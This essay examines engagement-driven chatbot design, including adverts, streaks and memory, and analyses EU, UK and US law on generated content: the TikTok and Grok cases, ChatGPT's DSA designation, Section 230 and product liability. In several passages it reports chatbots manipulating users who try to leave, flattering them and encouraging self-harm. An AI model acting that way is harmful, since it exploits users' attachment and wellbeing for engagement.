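A question at the end of a chatbot's reply can be useful, or it can just prolong the chat. A chatbot may need to ask which tablets someone is taking before it can answer safely, but it probably doesn't need to offer to turn the answer into a bedtime routine. Both invite another message, so a company that counts replies will score them the same. The company could instead test a version without the optional offers and check whether people still finish what they came to do.

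Memory saves people from explaining themselves again, but it also makes leaving harder, because a rival service starts without that history. If the company trains the model on users' ratings, stored details also give the model more ways to tailor its flattery.

Streaks reward people for using an app on consecutive days and take the reward away if they miss one. They may help someone practise a language, where regular use is the goal, but in a companion app they penalise someone for spending a day with friends instead. Levels work similarly. Ani, a companion that xAI added to Grok in July 2025, had an affection score that unlocked more sexual content as it rose.

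Human-like personas make all these features more effective. Ibrahim and colleagues describe research on how human-like cues build trust and emotional attachment, and how a cute appearance can make a machine seem powerless. People feel little guilt about closing ordinary software, but some participants in the goodbye experiment reassured the chatbot before they left.

### Adverts in chatbots

How a company earns money affects whether it gains from a longer conversation:

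profit from a user = subscription + messages × (advert income per message − computing cost per message)

Without adverts, each extra message from a subscriber on a flat monthly fee costs the company money. The company may still want subscribers to chat often, because people who use a service regularly are less likely to cancel. Once adverts earn more per message than the company spends on computing, every extra message is profitable in itself.

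OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for people on the free version and the cheapest subscription. It promised to label them, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT writes. It also promised not to optimise for the time people spend using ChatGPT. That month, Anthropic said it would keep Claude free of adverts, partly because advertising would give it a reason to prolong conversations that should be short. Anthropic sells subscriptions and was criticising a competitor, but advertising does create that incentive.

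The companion apps offer only weak evidence linking adverts to manipulation. PolyBuzz and Talkie carried adverts and had the highest rates of manipulative replies to users' goodbyes, but Chai also carried adverts and had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. Replika had no adverts, yet almost a third of its replies were manipulative. Subscriptions and paid extras also reward a company for keeping its users.

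Separating adverts from answers removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it would not help if a company later trained its model using purchases as a reward signal. The model could learn to recommend whatever a person is likely to buy, and the invented silicone watch case shows how this could lead to false claims.

### When a return visit is a good sign

People also come back to services that help them. Someone can use a chatbot every day to translate letters from her landlord without being manipulated, and a company that ignored return visits would lose a useful sign that its product works. Chai's results support this, since avoiding replies that users wanted to replace raised return visits twice as much as prolonging conversations did.

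In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about how much time people spent on ChatGPT than about whether they left having done what they came for. It also said that it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. Two months later, according to the New York Times, an internal memo set a goal of raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The goal is consistent with the public statement, but it gives staff a reason to prefer whichever version of ChatGPT brings more people back.

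Elon Musk has said that X should maximise "unregretted" user time. This is a better aim than maximising time alone, but a service can't tell from a click whether the user regrets the time they spent.

Return visits are a poor measure of whether a service helps the people most at risk. Visit counts don't distinguish a woman who comes back every night because a chatbot has helped her sleep from one who comes back because she can no longer sleep without it. To tell them apart, the company would have to ask users days later whether the conversations had helped, or remove a feature for a random group and see whether they miss it or are relieved. Both methods are slower than counting visits, and a dependent user may still report that she is happy.

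### Do break reminders work?

Since August 2025, ChatGPT has shown people a reminder to take a break during long sessions, which they can dismiss with a tap. Evidence from social media suggests that such a reminder will not change much. TikTok tested a prompt for teenagers after an hour of use, and their average time on the app fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents from a Kentucky lawsuit that NPR reported on in 2024.

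Limits that people choose for themselves appear to work better. In an experiment with about 2,000 American adults by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, those who could set daily limits on their phones cut their use of apps such as Facebook and YouTube by about 16% over 12 weeks. But these adults had agreed to join a study of phone use, and people who don't think they have a problem may never set a limit.

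In Chai's tests, adding a two-second delay before each reply shortened conversations by about 6%. Delays would be a crude remedy, because they would slow down someone translating a letter as much as someone who cannot stop talking. Removing features that override a user's decision to leave would be more precise. Flourish's record suggests that a companion app can let people say goodbye without pressing them to stay.

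### The EU's case against TikTok

In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it objects to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. It also says that TikTok's screen-time tools are easy to dismiss and that the company disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and change its recommender.

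A second set of findings, on protecting minors, followed in July. The third, on 6 November, concerned how ranking by engagement can make a feed repetitive. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* warns that endless videos about sadness, isolation or body image can harm vulnerable adults and children. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials called this EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major social network's engagement-based recommendations.

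*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the Commission's case rests on duties to assess the risks of a service's design and to reduce them with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The Commission therefore does not have to show that any single video is illegal. TikTok had added tools such as a "not interested" button, but the Commission judged that they did not reduce how often the feed recommended harmful material.

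TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The company can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its parent ByteDance's worldwide turnover. The maximum would be about $11 billion, based on the $186 billion that ByteDance reportedly hoped to take in 2025.

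Many of the features in the TikTok case have close equivalents in chatbots. An unprompted message is like a push notification, and an unnecessary closing question resembles autoplay. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to preferences that users state explicitly. The same principle would be easy to apply to a companion app when a user types that she is leaving.

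## Which laws reach generated content

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act, the law behind the TikTok case, in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared. The UK's Online Safety Act dates from 2023, and the main American law on liability for online content dates from 1996. Lawmakers wrote all three mainly for companies that carry other people's material or help users find it. Regulators and courts now have to decide whether rules meant for posts and search results also cover a chatbot's replies.

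### Three routes into the UK's Online Safety Act

The Act has no category for chatbots. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot, or the service it belongs to, lets users share content with each other, searches more than one website or database, or can produce pornography.

Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) explains that the sharing route includes a group chat in which several people talk to one chatbot, and a library of characters that users have made for others. Ofcom wrote the letter after users of one service created chatbots imitating Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British teenagers who had died. Anything such a character writes counts as user-generated content, even though the model composes it.

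A chatbot that answers a health question with live results from advice websites and patient forums counts as a search service. The rules on pornography impose a narrower duty to use highly effective age checks to keep children out. That duty does not protect an adult when someone alters their photograph to make them appear naked.

Suppose two chatbots run on the same model and are equally likely to encourage a suicidal user to harm himself.

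| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Can users share its replies with each other? | No | No |
| Does it search the live web? | Yes | No |
| Can it produce pornography? | No | No |
| Does the Act apply? | Yes, as a search service | No |

The company behind A must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, while the company behind B has no such duty. The company behind A could avoid the Act's duties by switching off web search, but this would also make the chatbot's answers less reliable.

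A's replies may not all fall under the Act either. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, a law firm's analysis, questions whether output from a chatbot that the provider controls is regulated content, even within a service the Act covers. The safety duties also depend on whether the content meets the legal definition of illegal content. Many offences depend on intent, and it is hard to say whose intent counts when a model wrote the words.

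### X and the Grok app

Ofcom contacted X about Grok's sexualised images on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. It aimed to find out whether X had assessed the risks before changing its service, tried to prevent people in the UK from seeing illegal images, removed such images quickly and kept children away from pornography (Ofcom, 2026). X falls under the Act because its users share content with each other, and Grok's account was posting pictures in their threads.

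The Grok app and website gave pictures privately to the person who asked for them. In early February, Ofcom decided not to investigate xAI over the standalone app, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. The same model could have made an identical picture of the same woman in either place. The other two routes offered little help, because a picture made from an uploaded photograph is hardly a search result, even though Grok can search the web, and the pornography rules would have required only age checks.

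Ofcom (2026) published an update on the X investigation on 14 October. The government's December account of the case mentions no finding against the company. If Ofcom concludes that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and let X respond. It can then impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases ask a court to have the site blocked.

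Even a finding against X would only partly protect British victims. The Act concerns what people in the UK can see, so X could comply by hiding a fake from British users while leaving it visible abroad.

### The British plan for standalone chatbots

On 16 February 2026, the government promised to close the gap, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). It did so by amending a criminal justice bill already before Parliament. According to the law firm CMS, the amendment lets ministers change the Online Safety Act through secondary legislation (regulations made under an existing Act) to deal with illegal AI-generated content. The bill became the Crime and Policing Act 2026 in April, according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026).

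That power has no effect until ministers use it. The UK government's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) describes a seven-week consultation on how to use it, which opened on 8 December 2026. The government is asking which services the rules should cover and what those services should have to do. The rules could cover image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and ministers intend to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom.

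Companies would have to assess and reduce the risk that their systems produce illegal content. This duty suits private chatbots better than takedown rules do. But the plan covers only illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, fraud and encouragement of suicide. A chatbot that wrongly tells someone to drink wine with sleeping tablets, or praises a user's imaginary discovery for three weeks, has probably not produced anything illegal.

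Secondary legislation is quicker to pass than a new Act, but Parliament can usually only accept or reject it, not amend it. If the new category is badly defined, members will have little chance to fix it.

### How the EU came to call ChatGPT a search engine

The Digital Services Act regulates intermediaries. A hosting service is an intermediary that stores information provided by users, at their request. An online platform, such as a social network, is a hosting service that also makes that information available to the public. A search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format", so a chatbot's written answer can count as a result.

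The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025 and 159.1 million in a later count. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that it was the first generative AI service in this tier and quotes the Commission's description of it as a "hybrid service".

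OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists the risks OpenAI must assess and reduce, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children, users' physical and mental wellbeing, fundamental rights, elections and public security. The list covers harm from lawful replies, which the British plan does not, so OpenAI may have to examine flattery and emotional dependence as well as criminal content.

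OpenAI must also undergo annual independent audits, publish a repository of its adverts and offer at least one recommender option that does not use profiling (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). The last duty is difficult to apply to a chatbot because nobody has yet settled what counts as a recommender inside a chat. If a reply that draws on stored memories is a recommendation, OpenAI may have to offer a version without them.

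Outside researchers may benefit most. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that approved researchers will be able to request internal data to study systemic risks. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers from news sites. Researchers without approval can demand only the service's publicly accessible data, so they will learn little about private conversations.

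### Search engine, platform or neither

Six months before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and a platform. Its search mode is easy to classify as a search engine. According to a figure they cite, ChatGPT searches the web for at least 46% of prompts, and it returns answers with links. Some websites opt out, but that doesn't rule out the classification, since Google doesn't index every page either.

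The case for treating ChatGPT as a platform rests mainly on custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files. OpenAI stores these at the creator's request, and other users can find and use the public ones. This closely matches the definition of a platform, although the number of people who use custom GPTs is unknown. Ordinary prompts don't qualify, because OpenAI stores them without showing them to the public.

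Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT acts as a search engine even when it answers without searching the web. They reason that training compresses much of the web into the model and that people use its answers for the same purpose as search results. This is less convincing, because the definition requires a search of websites, and a model that only predicts the next words in a sentence has not searched any. They also find ChatGPT's risks similarly serious to those of social networks and search engines. That is a good reason to regulate ChatGPT, but it does not show that it meets the definition of either service.

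Other lawyers object that a company whose model writes the content is not an intermediary. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), by Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo, explains that the law gave intermediaries special protection because they had no editorial control over what users posted. A chatbot's user provides only the prompt. If the company creates the answer, it resembles a publisher, and publishers fall outside the Act.

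Bassini and Palumbo nonetheless favour applying the Act, with AI companies accepting duties to manage risk in return for some of the protection that hosts enjoy. They add that the EU's AI Act leaves a gap because its rules on systemic risk apply to general-purpose models, while many safeguards belong in the app. Training can make a model less likely to encourage self-harm, but only the app can interrupt a session or contact an emergency service.

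A host is generally not liable for illegal material until it knows about it, and by then a private reply has usually already harmed the victim. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the platform label would have implied that a model's output is third-party material, which would have suited OpenAI. The search engine label does not directly imply this, and it leaves national courts room to treat an answer as the company's own statement, as two German courts have done with Google's summaries.

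### How much of ChatGPT the designation covers

The Commission counted users of ChatGPT's search feature but designated "ChatGPT", so it is unclear which uses the Act covers. In Stan's example, a request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the Act, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not, even though the conversation is more likely to influence the vote.

Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could be included, because OpenAI must assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and the chat could be one of these. However, the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, which is a precedent against including the chat. Bassini, in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, also regards the question as open, but thinks the Commission will be able to demand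 safeguards in the app for users' wellbeing, possibly including emergency mechanisms. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the designation defensible and expects its effect to depend on how the Commission applies it.

A narrow reading would be awkward to enforce. ChatGPT starts searches automatically, often in the middle of a conversation, so the Act could apply to a user's third question but not the fourth. A narrow reading would also leave out many of the most serious allegations against OpenAI, which concern long personal conversations that needed no search.

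### The Commission's case on Grok

X was already a very large platform, so the Commission could act against it without first classifying Grok. On 26 January 2026, it opened formal proceedings over X's use of Grok. A very large platform must assess risks before launching a feature that is likely to affect them critically. The Commission is investigating whether X did this for Grok, and whether it reduced the risk of sexual fakes and images that may amount to child sexual abuse material.

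Critics claim that X's risk reports omitted Grok. If they are right, the Commission has a fairly simple case on that point, because it can compare the reports with the dates on which X added each feature. Proving that X's safeguards were inadequate would take more evidence. Opening proceedings does not establish that X breached either duty.

As in the UK, the case concerns the social network. Bassini and Palumbo pointed out in April that the Commission could act against X, but that it was less clear whether it could act against Grok itself. ChatGPT's designation suggests a way to reach the Grok app, since that app also searches the web. However, the strictest duties would apply only if its search service had 45 million monthly users in the EU. The separate ban on nudification tools has no user threshold.

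### Section 230 and who "provided" a reply

American law approaches online services through liability rather than supervision. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If a forum member posts that wine is safe with sleeping tablets, an injured reader can sue the member but generally not the forum. The protection does not extend to federal criminal law, so it matters mostly in civil suits.

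The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, so a company that helps create a post can lose its protection. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court considered a website that made people looking for a flatmate state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. The court asked whether the site had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. It ruled that the site lost protection for the questions it had written and the answers it required, but kept it for what users chose to add in an open comment box.

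A chatbot company can argue that its model only rearranges what other people wrote, at a user's request. *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) gives that argument some support. Google's automatic preview of a web page had placed the words "indecency with a child", from an unrelated case, next to a man's name. An appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because the words came from someone else's page.

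But the further a reply departs from its sources, the weaker this argument becomes. A chatbot that copies a false accusation from a website is doing something close to what Google's preview does. When ChatGPT invented an embezzlement claim against the radio host Mark Walters, no third party had supplied the accusation. A photograph edited to show someone naked falls in between, since the user provides the picture and the unlawful idea, and the model generates the naked body.

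Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that Section 230 would not protect AI that writes poetry or polemics, because this goes beyond selecting other people's content. Two of the law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said it should not cover generative AI. Neither a judge's remark at a hearing nor a sponsor's later opinion binds a court. The first chatbot cases did little to settle the question because the defendants relied on other arguments. OpenAI has since listed Section 230 among its defences in *Raine*, so a California court may have to rule on it.

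### Suing over the design

Plaintiffs try to avoid Section 230 by suing over how a company built its product instead of what somebody published on it. Their model is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed, and young men died in a crash after using it at over 100 miles an hour. The appeals court let the parents' claim proceed because Snap could have fixed the filter without checking or removing anybody's messages.

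In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok recommended videos of a dangerous challenge. An appeals court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not protect. Other appeals courts have held that Section 230 does protect recommendations. Under *Anderson*'s reasoning, a new reply written by a company's AI should count as the company's own expression more easily than a recommendation of a stranger's video.

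A design claim still has to prove that the design was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Many American courts compare the design with a safer alternative, roughly as follows:

the design is defective if harm avoided > added cost + usefulness lost

A service can end a romantic role-play and show a crisis line when a teenager mentions suicide, with little effort and little loss of useful conversation. Refusing every conversation about death would block far more useful conversation. Plaintiffs therefore do better when they can point to a specific missing safeguard.

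Another obstacle is that product liability has traditionally applied to physical goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom guide to decide what to eat. The court ruled that the book's ideas were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. A chatbot company could make the same argument about a false medical answer.

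The main chatbot ruling so far, in *Garcia*, makes a similar distinction. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also let the claims against Google continue on the theory that it had supplied a component. This distinction between design and ideas is hard to apply because a chatbot's design shows mostly in what it writes. She ruled before hearing any evidence, other judges need not follow her decision, and because the case settled, no appeals court will review it.

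The EU has partly settled this question with its new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But its recitals exclude information itself, so someone in the EU who follows an AI's wrong answer may face the same difficulty as the readers of the mushroom guide.

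### The free-speech defence

The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, including damages awarded by a court. A company has trouble relying on both this protection and Section 230, because under Section 230 it must say that the words came from someone else, while a First Amendment defence is simplest if the words are its own.

Character Technologies avoided the contradiction by relying on its users' right to receive speech. It compared its characters with video games and films, which the Constitution protects even when they are violent or disturbing. Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' rights, but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She asked why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

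There are reasonable arguments for and against giving chatbot output constitutional protection. People read chatbots for ideas and stories, and a government that could freely punish a chatbot's political answers would have great power over what citizens learn. But the Constitution usually protects expression that somebody decided to make, and no person at Character Technologies chose the words that Sewell Setzer read. Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly questioned in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) whether a platform that leaves its moderation decisions to an AI tool is still expressing a human choice.

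A ruling that chatbot output is speech would not end these lawsuits. People can be liable for defamation and fraud even though both consist of words. In 2019, the highest court in Massachusetts rejected Michelle Carter's free-speech defence and upheld her manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend, when she was 17, to go through with his suicide. Her conviction depended on her own reckless conduct, whereas in a chatbot case a court would have to look for fault in what the company knew and which safeguards it left out.
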